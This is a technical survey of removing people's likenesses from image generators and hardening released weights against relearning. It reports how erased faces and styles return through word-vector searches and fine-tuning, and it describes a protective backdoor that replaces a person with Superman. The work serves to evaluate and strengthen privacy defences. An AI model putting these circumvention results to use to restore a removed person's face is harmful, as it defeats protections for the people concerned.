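Shi and colleagues compared IREU on FastComposer with BIA, which changes the denoiser, and with a simple baseline that pushes the whole encoder output away from the original. The table's scores for new photos compare the generated face with a photo of the removed person that unlearning did not use. The next column shows how often 54 participants thought that pictures from before and after unlearning showed the same person. The last column is the before-and-after similarity for other people, which should stay high.

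| People removed | Method | Similarity, new photos | Judged the same person | Similarity, other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BIA | 0.18 | 27.9% | 0.82 |
| 1 | Simple baseline | 0.16 | 8.3% | 0.51 |
| 1 | IREU | 0.15 | 7.0% | 0.85 |
| 5 | BIA | 0.32 | 59.0% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Simple baseline | 0.19 | 11.8% | 0.20 |
| 5 | IREU | 0.15 | 12.5% | 0.78 |

FastComposer's pictures of people whom IREU did not remove scored about 0.55 against their input photos, so 0.15 is a large drop. The simple baseline removes the targeted people about as well as IREU, but with five people to remove, it also removes almost everyone else. Restricting the change to the marked entries prevents most of that damage.

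When Shi and colleagues put an encoder trained to remove five people into PhotoMaker without further training, the similarity between outputs before and after the change was 0.14 for the removed people and 0.84 for others. PhotoMaker and the original generator both use CLIP to encode photos, so this result doesn't show what would happen in generators that use another encoder.

Shi and colleagues argue that changing the model also protects photos already in circulation. That holds when a company runs the generator on its own servers, but an attacker who runs it at home can download CLIP's original encoder and put it back. LEGATO has the same weakness if a developer releases its weights, because the original generator remains intact underneath the added networks.

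### People who look similar

Unlearning has to affect more than one exact code or embedding, or the model could still generate the removed person from a different photo of her. The supplement to *SUGAR* reports that after the method removed five people using ordinary photos, similarity was 0.30 for those photos, 0.28 for versions with glasses and 0.34 for versions with tattoos.

This breadth can also affect people who look like the person being removed. GUIDE's adjacency loss is designed to change the faces around her code, on the assumption that photos of one person lie close together. The loss can't distinguish another photo of her from an equally close photo of her sister.

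SUGAR trains the generator to forget codes up to 15 units from the removed person's and is designed to protect codes 30 units away. Nguyen and colleagues then sampled faces at distances from 35 to 65 units. Faces at 35 and 40 units still shifted visibly toward the replacement, although they were outside the region SUGAR was designed to change. Faces farther away stayed almost the same. The supplement shows this in pictures without scores, and the faces are artificial, so the test doesn't establish how often removing a person would change a real relative's face.

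For other methods, the evidence is less direct. When Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues left out PIU's preservation loss, other people drifted toward the anchor, with an ISM of 0.40 to the anchor and 0.23 to themselves. With the loss, these values were 0.02 and 0.71. But the 0.71 is an average over people in the dataset, most of whom probably look nothing like the person removed. The same objection applies to IREU's scores for other people, and Mandela, Clinton and Obama do not look much like Einstein. Grebe and colleagues themselves call for tests on harmless cases close to whatever a method removes. For faces, that would mean choosing the people in a dataset who look most like the person removed and reporting the worst score among them.

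### People the model never knew

If a generator hasn't learned a private person's face, it invents one for her name, so erasing the name would only change the invented face. But a generator that takes a code, an embedding or a photo can draw her even if she wasn't in its training data. Seo and colleagues found that GUIDE works at least as well for such people. Similarity on the photo used was 0.03 for people from CelebA-HQ, who were not in EG3D's training data, and 0.06 for people who were. "Unlearning" is a slightly misleading word here, since the generator had learned nothing about her in particular and the developer is blocking a region of faces that includes hers.

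PIU could in principle do the same for Arc2Face, which accepts an embedding of anyone's face. However, Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues tested PIU only on people from a dataset used to train Arc2Face, because the model's difficulty with unfamiliar faces could be mistaken for successful removal. It is therefore unknown how well PIU protects people who were not in the training data.

To get this protection, a private person has to know about each generator that might be used against her, apply to its developer, and provide at least one photo. The developer then has to act before releasing the weights. Developers can list celebrities for removal without asking them. None of these objectives includes a term that makes later training harder, so an attacker with the weights can still try to fine-tune the model on the private person's photos, as in ordinary personalization, or to make it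 relearn a removed celebrity.

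## Testing whether a removed person can be learned again

An attacker who downloads a generator can search for an input other than a removed person's name that produces her face, or train the model further until it generates her face again. Both are forms of relearning, and their success depends partly on how the removal changed the model.

### Suppression and removal

An unlearning method can suppress a celebrity's likeness by breaking the link between her name and her face without changing what the denoiser has learned about the face. Her name then produces somebody else, but another input may still produce her. True removal would leave the model with no more information about her than about someone it was never trained on.

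Typing the name can't distinguish the two, since the result is a different face either way. Three other tests give more information:

| Test | What the tester uses | What it means if the face returns |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a new input | Photos of the removed person, with the weights unchanged | The model can still draw her |
| Fine-tune on other people | No photos of the removed person | The weights still held her likeness |
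| Fine-tune on the removed person | Photos of her | An attacker can restore her, but the model may have learned her face from scratch |

### Searching for another input

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) suspected that erasure methods merely filter the prompt. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, they tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using artistic styles, objects, nudity and two people, Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie. Their attack adapts Textual Inversion, which learns a new word vector from example pictures without changing the model's weights.

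For each of the two actors, the test used 25 photos to find a vector and then generated 500 pictures with it. The table shows how often an automatic celebrity detector named the right actor, averaged over both.

| Erasure method | With the actor's name | With the new word vector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | – |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.3% | 47.0% |
| ESD | 0.4% | 60.7% |
| UCE | 0.0% | 62.3% |
| Selective Amnesia | 4.8% | 67.1% |
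| Safe Latent Diffusion | 5.0% | 72.3% |
| Negative Prompt | 44.7% | 73.2% |
| Ablating Concepts | 1.9% | 76.6% |

On average, recognition rose from 8% to 66%, as the paper's table implies, though its text gives 67%. Safe Latent Diffusion and Negative Prompt only steer generation, so someone running the model at home could switch them off. The other five methods change the weights, but the search still got around them.

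The search uses photos of the actor, so it might teach the model a face instead of finding one already there. To check this, Pham and colleagues ran Textual Inversion on an unmodified model for four film characters. It worked much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099, who rarely or never appeared in the training data, than for Sonic and Miles Morales, who appeared often. It also worked worse for the digit zero on a small model trained without zeros. They found that vectors learned on models with Van Gogh's style erased also produced that style on the original model, which suggests that erasure had moved the style to a different input without deleting it.

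The control is less convincing for real people. A model that was never trained on Spider-Man 2099 lacks his costume, but a model that was never trained on a particular woman can still generate faces, and a word vector may be able to pick out hers. Anti-DreamBooth reports FDFR and ISM separately, but multiplying its published averages gives Textual Inversion an FSS of 0.47 on clean photos, not far below DreamBooth's 0.59. Some of those people may have been in the generator's training data, so this result doesn't show whether the search can reproduce a face the model wasn't trained on. A better control would run the same search for people who weren't in the training data. The attack clearly works on famous actors, though the search may be partly teaching the model their faces rather than only finding them.

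Other attacks look for an ordinary text prompt instead of a word vector. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one, PEZ, that needs only a picture of the erased subject and CLIP, an image and text encoder. An attacker can therefore prepare the prompt without access to the generator, so the attack is a concern even for companies that keep their weights private.

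### Fine-tuning on other people

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, removed 100 celebrities at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities. They wanted to imitate a well-meaning user who improves a downloaded model. The same celebrity detector then checked pictures generated from the removed people's names:

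| Unlearning method | Recognized after removal | Recognized after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% |
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% |

None of the new training pictures showed the removed people, so their likenesses must have remained in the weights. This is stronger evidence of suppression than the word-vector search, because that search used photos of its targets. SDD and SalUn had failed to remove some people even before the new training, but with EraseDiff the share of recognizable pictures rose from zero to more than two thirds. With ESD on Stable Diffusion 2.1, recognition rose from 29% to 93%. After MACE removed ten celebrities, their faces began to return within only 20 fine-tuning steps.

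The fine-tuning pictures were portraits and other images of named celebrities, much like those requested in the test. Training on them may have restored the model's general response to a celebrity's name. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether fine-tuning on landscapes would also bring the faces back.

Suriyakumar and colleagues analyze the effect in a much simpler denoiser, which estimates the noise by multiplying the noisy picture by a matrix $W$. Suppose removal has set $W$ to zero in a group of directions $C$, and $P_C$ keeps only the part of a matrix in those directions. They prove that the gradient of further training satisfies

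$$\lVert P_C\nabla_W L\rVert \ge 2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ measures the overlap between $C$ and the directions in which the new pictures push the weights. For this simple model, the exact gradient is

$$P_C\nabla_W L = -2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;P_C$$

The new pictures don't appear in this expression. The random noise used in training extends in every direction, so any further training starts to fill in the part of $W$ that removal had emptied. But this denoiser doesn't represent names or faces, so the analysis can't explain why the same person comes back or why UCE was so resistant.

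UCE stayed below 1% even when Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned every weight in the denoiser. They suggest that it holds up because it directly edits cross-attention to map a celebrity's name to something general, such as "a person". But the word-vector search recovered Pitt and Jolie from UCE models 62% of the time. UCE seems to have blocked the names thoroughly while leaving the faces available through other inputs. A developer who ran only the fine-tuning test would have concluded that the faces were gone.

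Both studies count how often a detector picks the right name, which can miss a partial likeness. In experiments with PIU, Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues matched each generated face to the closest person in their dataset. For most of the 50 removed people, the closest match was almost never the removed person, although the average similarity to that person was still 0.31. A relearning test should therefore report similarity scores as well as the share of correct names.

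### Learning something the model never saw

Even perfect removal might not stop an attacker who fine-tunes on the person's photos. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, tested a similar problem with painting. They filtered out pictures that seemed to contain art, then trained a text-to-image model from scratch on the remaining photographs, about 9 million in total. A manual check of 10,000 of these found 71 with some kind of art, mostly sculptures, and no paintings. The text encoder had learned from text alone, so it had no visual knowledge of art.

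They then trained a separate LoRA add-on for each of 17 artists, using 9 to 50 paintings. In a study with 42 participants, 76% judged the add-on's pictures a better match for the artist's style than pictures Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from the artist's name. The add-ons did about as well on the photo-only model as on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on millions of artworks.

Methods that leave the weights unchanged did badly on the photo-only model. StyleAligned, which copies the style of a reference picture without training, had a style score of 0.47 on Stable Diffusion and 0.22 on the photo-only model. Textual Inversion failed to reproduce Van Gogh's style at all on the photo-only model. However, Ren and colleagues tried only this artist and show only pictures, without scores.

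So a model can pass the word-vector test because it lacks the knowledge, but an attacker can still add that knowledge by fine-tuning. Pham and colleagues excluded fine-tuning from their study for a similar reason, calling it a trivial way to restore an erased concept.

### From styles to faces

A strict equivalent for faces would be a generator trained without any faces and then fine-tuned on a few portraits. Ordinary personalization is easier because the model has already learned to generate faces in general. Even if a developer removed a celebrity perfectly, an attacker could personalize the model on her photos, just as they could for a private person whose likeness it had never learned.

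Other parts of the art experiment apply less well to faces. People may recognize a style from colors and brushwork even when much of the picture is wrong. The painter Alan Kenny let Ren and colleagues train an add-on with 11 of his works. He found the compositions weak but said people who knew his art would recognize it. A face with errors of that size might no longer look like the same person. The add-ons were also trained on more examples than the four or so photos that personalization tests typically use.

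The failure of Textual Inversion on the photo-only model is also a poor guide to how the method would work on faces. That model lacked the whole category of painting, while a generator with one person removed can still draw on all the other faces it learned. Recovering the removed person's likeness through a new word vector is therefore weaker evidence that the model retained it than recovering a painter's style would be.

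A fairer test for faces would measure how quickly the model can relearn a removed person. Let $n(p)$ be the number of fine-tuning steps before generated pictures of person $p$ reach a chosen match threshold. An evaluator could measure $n$ on the unlearned model for the removed person and for several people the original model never learned, using the same number of photos for each. If $n$ is consistently lower for the removed person, the model has kept some information about her. If $n$ is about the same for her as for the others, the removal may be complete, but $n$ also shows how little fine-tuning an attacker needs to undo it.

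### Training a model to resist relearning

One response is to prepare the model for fine-tuning during unlearning. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, repeatedly fine-tune a copy of the model on the erased content, as an attacker would. They then adjust the original so that this fine-tuning achieves less. If $\theta$ are the model's weights, $\theta^{FT}$ the copy's weights after fine-tuning, $D_f$ the pictures to forget and $D_r$ the pictures to retain, the added objective is to minimize

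$$-L(\theta^{FT};D_f)-\zeta\left[L(\theta^{FT};D_r)-L(\theta;D_r)\right]$$

The left-hand term keeps the loss on the erased content high after the attack. The term in brackets, weighted by $\zeta$, makes the attack damage related abilities that the model had kept. For a single fine-tuning step of size $\tau$, the objective is approximately

$$-L(\theta;D_f)+\tau\lVert g_f\rVert_2^2+\tau\zeta\, g_f^\top g_r$$

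where $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the loss on the two sets of pictures. A small $g_f$ makes each step of the attack less effective. A negative $g_f^\top g_r$ means that a step toward the erased content makes the model worse at what it was supposed to keep.

The tests covered nudity, cartoon characters and artists' styles, but no real person's face. For nudity, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 models for up to 300 steps on pictures of the erased content. The table shows the percentage of generated pictures in which a detector found nudity, with ordinary unlearning first and meta-unlearning second. The percentage was 97% before any unlearning. RECE extends UCE by repeatedly finding and blocking new inputs that bring the content back.

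| Unlearning method | Before fine-tuning | After 50 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD (one variant) | 6% / 0% | 23% / 4% | 54% / 38% |
| SDD | 1% / 0% | 43% / 15% | 54% / 35% |
| UCE | 17% / 1% | 28% / 18% | 58% / 43% |
| RECE | 5% / 4% | 11% / 6% | 23% / 15% |

Meta-unlearning slowed relearning in every case but didn't stop it. With ESD, the resistant model reached 30% after 200 steps, while the ordinary one had reached 25% after 100, so the delay at that point was no more than about 100 steps. For comparison, the attacker in the Anti-DreamBooth tests trained for 1,000 steps, although a step doesn't represent the same amount of training in both experiments.

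UCE resisted fine-tuning on unrelated celebrities in the earlier experiment, but in this one, fine-tuning on the erased content itself raised its score from 17% to 58%. The subject might explain the difference, since a name is easier to block than something as broad as nudity. The attacker's choice of training data also matters, so a test should include fine-tuning on both the erased content and other content.

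Related abilities that had been damaged also began to recover. After one step of fine-tuning, the resistant model's picture for "woman" had no human features. Over the next 11 steps, human figures gradually returned, though their quality remained low. Gao and colleagues do not show later stages of this recovery.

Meta-unlearning, which makes a model resist relearning erased content through fine-tuning, gave almost no additional protection against attacks that search for prompts to restore that content. One such attack succeeded 64.8% of the time against RECE alone and 62.7% of the time against RECE with meta-unlearning.

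Applying this method to faces could also interfere with harmless training. The ability most closely related to drawing one person is probably drawing people in general. If training on a removed celebrity's photos damages that ability, training on photos of a user's own relative might too. Gao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless pictures didn't damage the model, but they tested a model trained to forget nudity, not a face. The method also needs examples of the content to forget, so a developer would have to know in advance whom to protect.

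### What the tests of face-specific methods cover

The main experiments on SUGAR and PIU do not include an attacker who fine-tunes the model on photos of the removed person or of other people. The LEGATO and IREU results in the previous section also come from models that were not modified after the removal, so they provide no evidence about relearning.

SUGAR's closest test of relearning removes people in four rounds, each starting from the model produced by the previous round. Nguyen and colleagues report that the model continued to forget the people requested in each round while preserving others. Each later round is a form of further training on other people's faces, as in the celebrity experiment. But every round used SUGAR's unlearning objective, whereas an attacker would train the model to draw faces.

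Another useful test would search for new inputs that still produce the removed person's face. SUGAR trains the generator to forget a person's latent code and nearby codes, but a code farther away might still produce that face. PIU trains on mixtures of the removed person's face embeddings, so embeddings outside that region might still produce it too. The main experiments on these methods use codes or embeddings computed from photos and don't search for others.

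LEGATO and IREU, the encoder-only method of Shi and colleagues, by design suppress a person's likeness rather than remove it, because both keep the original parts of the model that draw faces.

An attacker with a few photos of a person removed by PIU may not need to undo any of these changes, because they can personalize an unmodified copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead.

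## Hardening released weights against learning a person

After unlearning removes a person from a generator, an attacker can still fine-tune the model on photos of that person. Before releasing a model, developers can try to block fine-tuning on chosen content through weight hardening, also called immunization. Fine-tuning on the protected person should then fail, while users should still be able to fine-tune the model on their own subjects and get normal responses to ordinary prompts.

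Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, introduced this approach for text-to-image generators. Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, added a step that helps the model retain harmless content. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Perturb a Model, Not an Image*, designed a method called APDM to protect one particular person. *PersGuard* describes a hidden response that replaces the person in the attacker's pictures. Only the last two report scores for real faces:

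| Method | Base model | What the tests protected | Images of each subject | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 10 personal objects, 10 object classes, 8 art styles, nudity | 4–6 photos of each personal object | Example pictures without scores |
| GIFT | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 26 objects, 10 art styles, explicit content | More than 8 photos of each object, split between defender and attacker | None |
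| APDM | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 | People, dogs and a few objects, one at a time | 4 photos of each person | Yes |
| PersGuard | Mostly Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 30 objects and animals, 5 people | At least 15 photos of each person in the dataset | Five in one model |

### The same problem with the roles changed

Let $\theta$ be the weights that the developer will release and $\phi$ the parameters that an attacker trains. With LoRA, $\phi$ is the add-on. With Textual Inversion it is the vector for a new word, and with DreamBooth it starts as a copy of $\theta$. Zheng and Yeh write the developer's problem as

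$$\max_{\theta}\ L(\theta,\phi^*;\,x_{def})\quad\text{where}\quad \phi^*=\arg\min_{\phi}\,L(\theta,\phi;\,x_{att})$$

Here $L$ is the attacker's personalization loss, and $x_{def}$ and $x_{att}$ are separate samples from the pictures of the target. In the inner problem, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model as well as possible. In the outer problem, the developer changes the starting weights so that the attacker's best result is still bad.

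Computing protective perturbations involves the same kind of two-level problem, but the defender changes the pixels of her photos instead of the model's starting weights. She knows which photos she is publishing but has to guess the attacker's model, while a developer who hardens weights knows the model exactly but has to guess the photos. Because hardening puts the protection in the weights, purifying the photos or mixing in clean ones should no longer help the attacker.

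The perturbation budget has a counterpart as well. A protected photo must still look like the original, and a hardened model must still draw everything else. The formula above contains no such limit, so a developer could satisfy it by ruining the model. Later methods therefore add a term for content the model should keep:

$$\min_{\theta}\ -L(\theta,\phi^*;\,x_{person})+\lambda\,L(\theta;\,x_{other})$$

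A real attacker can train for longer than the simulated one, or use a different method. Weights that draw the person exist, since fine-tuning the original model finds them, and the objective doesn't guarantee that an attacker can't reach them from the hardened model. Hardening is therefore better understood as making those weights take longer to reach. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, found that several such methods, including IMMA, weakened substantially when the attacker trained differently from the simulated one.

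### IMMA: simulating the attacker

Solving the inner problem completely would take a full fine-tuning run for every change to the released weights. IMMA approximates it with a single training step and repeats this loop:

1. Draw two batches of pictures of the target.
2. Take one step of the attacker's training on one batch, continuing from the result of the previous round.
3. If the attacker's method changes the generator's own weights, copy those changes into the model.
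4. Change the model's cross-attention layers by one step that raises the loss on the other batch.

The simulated attack continues from one round to the next, so its single steps add up to a longer attack. When Zheng and Yeh restarted it each round, or skipped the copying, the attacker's fine-tuning succeeded. They also tried raising the loss without a simulated attacker, but this ruined the model. After they hardened it against a wooden pot, it produced poor pictures when they fine-tuned it on a purse.

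To measure protection, they compared each generated picture with photos of the object. If $s_0$ is the similarity without hardening and $s_1$ the similarity with it, the score is the relative drop, $(s_0-s_1)/s_0$. They used a different rare word for the attack than for the hardening, since a developer can't know which word an attacker will choose. The table gives the drop measured with two general image-comparison networks, DINO and CLIP.

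| Attacker's method | Average drop, DINO | Lowest and highest of ten objects, DINO | Average drop, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 37% | 7% and 53% | 9% |
| DreamBooth with LoRA | 28% | 1% and 48% | 7% |
| DreamBooth | 12% | -15% and 29% | 2% |

Protection was weakest against full DreamBooth, which changes the most weights. For a chair and a lighthouse, hardening increased the similarity between the generated pictures and the real objects. Zheng and Yeh attribute this to DreamBooth failing to learn these objects even without hardening. In their user study, all 30 participants found the pictures from unhardened models closer to the real objects.

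IMMA did better at stopping a model from relearning something that had been erased from it. Zheng and Yeh erased ten object classes with ESD, one at a time, and then fine-tuned with LoRA on generated pictures of the erased class. A classifier recognized the class in 45.5% of the resulting pictures without hardening and in 2.2% with it. But hardening also lowered recognition of the other nine classes, from 70.6% to 49.3% on average. In the worst case, hardening against garbage trucks lowered recognition of the other classes from 63.8% to 25.5%.

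The evidence that users can still personalize the model on other subjects is indirect. Zheng and Yeh found that, in every case, hardening changed the fine-tuned model's pictures of the target more than its pictures of other objects. This shows that the effect is selective, but the other objects could still have become harder to learn.

The study's only evidence for faces is example pictures in which fine-tuning with DreamBooth and LoRA no longer reproduces the target person. In other examples, a model hardened against DreamBooth also resists Textual Inversion, and vice versa. Hardening against one concept took about six minutes on a single graphics card, roughly as long as the attack it simulates.

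### GIFT: retaining harmless content

GIFT keeps the two levels but has no simulated attacker. The inner step trains on 500 generated pictures from the same general category as the target, so that the model retains them. The outer step changes the cross-attention layers to minimize

$$L_{immunize} = -L(\theta;\,x_m)+\beta\sum_{j}\lVert h_j-n_j\rVert^2$$

where $x_m$ are pictures of the content to block and $h_j$ is the output of the denoiser's layer $j$ when it processes them. The noise $n_j$ is random but has the same mean and variance as $h_j$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term.

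The first term makes the model's final answers worse, and the second makes its inner layers respond to the blocked content as if it were noise. Abdalla and colleagues included the second term because a model can answer badly while its inner layers still hold useful information, which fine-tuning could bring back. By a standard result in information theory, the final output can't contain more information about the input than the inner layers do, so removing information from those layers also limits what the output can contain.

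The study also derives how the two steps interact. If $g_P$ and $g_I$ are the gradients of the retention and hardening losses, $\alpha_P$ and $\alpha_I$ the sizes of the steps, and $H_I$ the matrix of second derivatives of the hardening loss, then one round changes the cross-attention weights $\psi$ to approximately

$$\psi-\alpha_P g_P-\alpha_I g_I+\alpha_P\alpha_I H_I\,g_P$$

The last term appears because GIFT calculates the hardening step at weights that the retention step has updated. Abdalla and colleagues credit this term with keeping the two goals from working against each other. But a term like this arises whenever training alternates between two losses, so it doesn't by itself explain an advantage over other alternating methods.

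On average over the 26 objects, GIFT was somewhat less effective than IMMA at blocking learning of the target. Models hardened with GIFT learned other objects much better than those hardened with IMMA, with similarity scores close to those of an unhardened model. The study plots these averages as curves over fine-tuning.

The protection wears off with continued fine-tuning, as the curves for art styles show. When the attacker fine-tuned on Van Gogh's style, a model that had only erased the style relearned it by step 100. GIFT prevented this until about step 600, after which the model began to reproduce its training pictures and ignore the prompt. For a face, that would still be a partial success for the defender, because the attacker already has the photos and wants the person in a new scene. But a model that can reproduce a portrait has learned at least some of the likeness, and measuring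 how much would require a test with faces.

The same hardening also resisted LoRA, as expected, since GIFT doesn't prepare for a particular attack. In the tests on explicit content, training the model for 1,000 more steps on harmless pictures made it better at learning other content. It also unexpectedly increased the model's resistance, which Abdalla and colleagues don't explain.

GIFT warns that its method may damage harmless content that looks like the blocked content. This is the main difficulty with faces, because a protected person has the same basic features as everyone else. None of GIFT's tests measures whether a model hardened against one person can still learn another.

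### APDM: why simply raising the loss fails

Lee and colleagues begin with the obvious loss for protecting a person:

$$L_{naive}=-L_{per}+\lambda L_{keep}$$

$L_{per}$ is the model's error on her photos, which the developer wants to raise. $L_{keep}$ is DreamBooth's prior-preservation term, the error on generic pictures of people, which should stay low. They argue that this loss can't achieve both goals, in three steps:

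- At a minimum, the gradient of the whole loss is zero, so $\nabla L_{per}=\lambda\nabla L_{keep}$. The two gradients point in the same direction.
- Write $g_1=\nabla L_{per}$ and $g_2=\nabla L_{keep}$, and set $\lambda=1$ for simplicity. A small training step raises $L_{per}$ only if $\lVert g_1\rVert^2>g_1^\top g_2$, and it lowers $L_{keep}$ only if $\lVert g_2\rVert^2>g_1^\top g_2$.
- If the gradients point in the same direction, these conditions become $\lVert g_1\rVert>\lVert g_2\rVert$ and $\lVert g_2\rVert>\lVert g_1\rVert$, which can't both be true.

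The algebra is correct, but it proves less than Lee and colleagues conclude. No small step can improve both of two competing goals at the minimum of a loss that combines them. This is also true of the loss they propose instead, which also contains $L_{keep}$. The failure is more likely due to $-L_{per}$ having no lower limit. Training can always reduce it further by making the estimates for her photos worse, and the damage spreads to other pictures. This fits their experiment, in which the quality of ordinary pictures kept getting worse over 800 steps at every value of $\lambda$ they tried, including 10 and 15.

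Their own loss compares two pictures at a time. One is a photo of the protected person, $x^-$. The other, $x^+$, is a picture that the original model generated from a generic prompt. For each of them, let $r$ be the increase in the model's error since the start of protection:

$$r=\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\rVert_2^2-\lVert\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\rVert_2^2$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original weights. The protective loss is then

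$$L_{DPO}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(r^- - r^+)\big)\right],\qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

Lee and colleagues' method, Direct Protective Optimization, adapts Direct Preference Optimization, which trains language models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

The loss falls as the error on her photos grows relative to the error on generic pictures, but by less and less. With $\beta=1$, it starts at 0.69, when both increases are zero. If $r^-$ exceeds $r^+$ by 2, the loss is 0.13, and if the difference is 6, it is 0.002. The loss can't fall below zero, so widening the difference further barely lowers it, and training puts almost no further pressure on the weights that could damage the rest of the model.

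APDM adds $L_{keep}$ to this loss and alternates between personalization and protection:

1. Copy the current weights of the model.
2. Personalize the copy on her photos for 20 steps, as DreamBooth would.
3. After each step, calculate the gradient of the protective loss for the copy in its current state.
4. Add up the 20 gradients, use the sum to update the original weights, and discard the copy.
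5. Repeat this 800 times.

One way to try to harden a model before release is to simulate the attack on copies of it and apply the copies' gradients to the original weights, so that each update prepares the model for several stages of the attack at once. This resembles ASPL, the Anti-DreamBooth method that retrains its surrogate model, except that each round updates the model to be released instead of the photos. Applying the copies' gradients to the original weights is an approximation, because it ignores how changing the starting weights would alter the later training steps.

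The simulation made pictures of the person much less similar to her photos. Their DINO similarity was 0.45 without it, and 0.34, 0.21 and 0.14 with 5, 10 and 20 simulated steps.

### How well APDM protects a person

The table shows DINO similarity for people, with and without hardening. The attacker used clean photos in every row, and DreamBooth in every row except the third.

| Test | No protection | APDM |
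|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Custom Diffusion, which trains only part of the cross-attention | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Another rare word | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| New prompts for the generated pictures | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 12 photos that the developer had not used | 0.69 | 0.19 |

For comparison, Anti-DreamBooth's perturbations reduced the similarity from 0.70 to 0.53 when the attacker had only perturbed photos, and had no effect when only one photo was perturbed. APDM's result on unfamiliar photos is especially useful, because a developer will never have every picture of a person. Changing the rare word, which takes an attacker no effort, weakened the protection most.

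DINO compares whole pictures, so these scores can't be converted into ISM or into matches by a face recognizer. In a user study, 25 people saw photos of someone and one generated picture for each of four protection methods. Asked which picture was hardest to recognize as the same person, they chose APDM's in 86% of cases and Anti-DreamBooth's in 7%. These choices rank the methods but don't show how often participants could recognize the person.

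Hardening may also cover only a small number of faces. The published code for *APDM* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) includes sample data for four people and four dogs, with a separate protection run for each.

Ordinary pictures became slightly worse. Their FID, measured against real photos, rose from 26.0 to 28.9, and their score on GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains what the prompt specifies, fell from 0.43 to 0.40. When Lee and colleagues personalized protected models on other subjects, similarity fell from 0.49 to 0.42 for a cat but rose from 0.61 to 0.76 for a sneaker and from 0.70 to 0.72 for a pair of glasses.

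None of these other subjects was a person, so a model that could no longer learn any face could pass the same test. To rule this out, an evaluator would have to harden a model against learning one person and then personalize it on other people, including some who look like the first.

### PersGuard: learning the photos in advance

A backdoor is a response hidden in a model that appears only after a particular trigger. PersGuard uses the rare word in the attacker's prompt as the trigger and offers three protective outputs:

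- A pattern backdoor puts a visible warning mark on the picture.
- An erasure backdoor leaves the subject out and shows only a background.
- A target backdoor replaces the subject with something else, such as Superman for a person.

The attacker's fine-tuning overwrites ordinary backdoors. PersGuard addresses this by training the model on the person's photos in advance, so that the attacker's training changes little. This is almost the reverse of IMMA, which makes the model bad at those photos.

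It combines three losses. For the target version, the behavior loss links the rare word to the replacement:

$$L_{BB}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{id})-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c_{tar})\rVert_2^2$$

A prompt $c_{id}$ with the rare word, such as "a sks person in a café", now gets the response that the original model gives to the replacement prompt $c_{tar}$, such as "Superman in a café". The preservation loss keeps the response to prompts without the rare word, $c_{pr}$, unchanged:

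$$L_{PP}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{pr})-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c_{pr})\rVert_2^2$$

The retention loss is the attacker's own loss on the protected photos, with the training prompt $c_{train}$ that the attacker will probably use:

$$L_{BR}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{train})-\epsilon\rVert_2^2$$

The total is $L_{BB}+0.5\,L_{PP}+0.1\,L_{BR}$.

Fine-tuning changes the weights less when the model's noise estimates are already accurate. The retention loss has made them accurate for the protected photos, so fine-tuning on those photos leaves the backdoor in place. Photos of anyone else produce larger errors and larger changes, which overwrite the backdoor. Because the released weights have been trained on the protected person's photos, someone who guesses the training prompt might get that person's face without any fine-tuning. An evaluation should check for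 this.

The main test used objects and animals. The table gives the DINO similarity between the pictures an attacker generates and the photos used for fine-tuning. This similarity should be low for protected subjects and high for the rest.

| Version | Protected subject | Others of the same class | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Pattern | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
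| Erasure | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Target | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The erasure and target versions distinguish well between a protected subject and others in its class. The pattern version doesn't, and would also spoil pictures for some ordinary users. All three raised FID on general prompts from 12.4 to between 13.2 and 13.4.

A test that left out one loss at a time confirmed that the retention loss is essential. Without it, the attacker's pictures had a similarity of about 0.95 to the protected subject, compared with 0.77 with all three losses. Even 0.77 is far above the table's average of 0.30, so protection may vary considerably between subjects.

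For faces, PersGuard's developers chose five people from CelebA-HQ at random and protected all of them in one model, with Superman as the replacement:

| Similarity of the attacker's pictures to | No protection, five people | PersGuard, five people |
|---|---|---|
| The real person | 0.75–0.91 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Superman | 0.59–0.66 | 0.95–0.97 |

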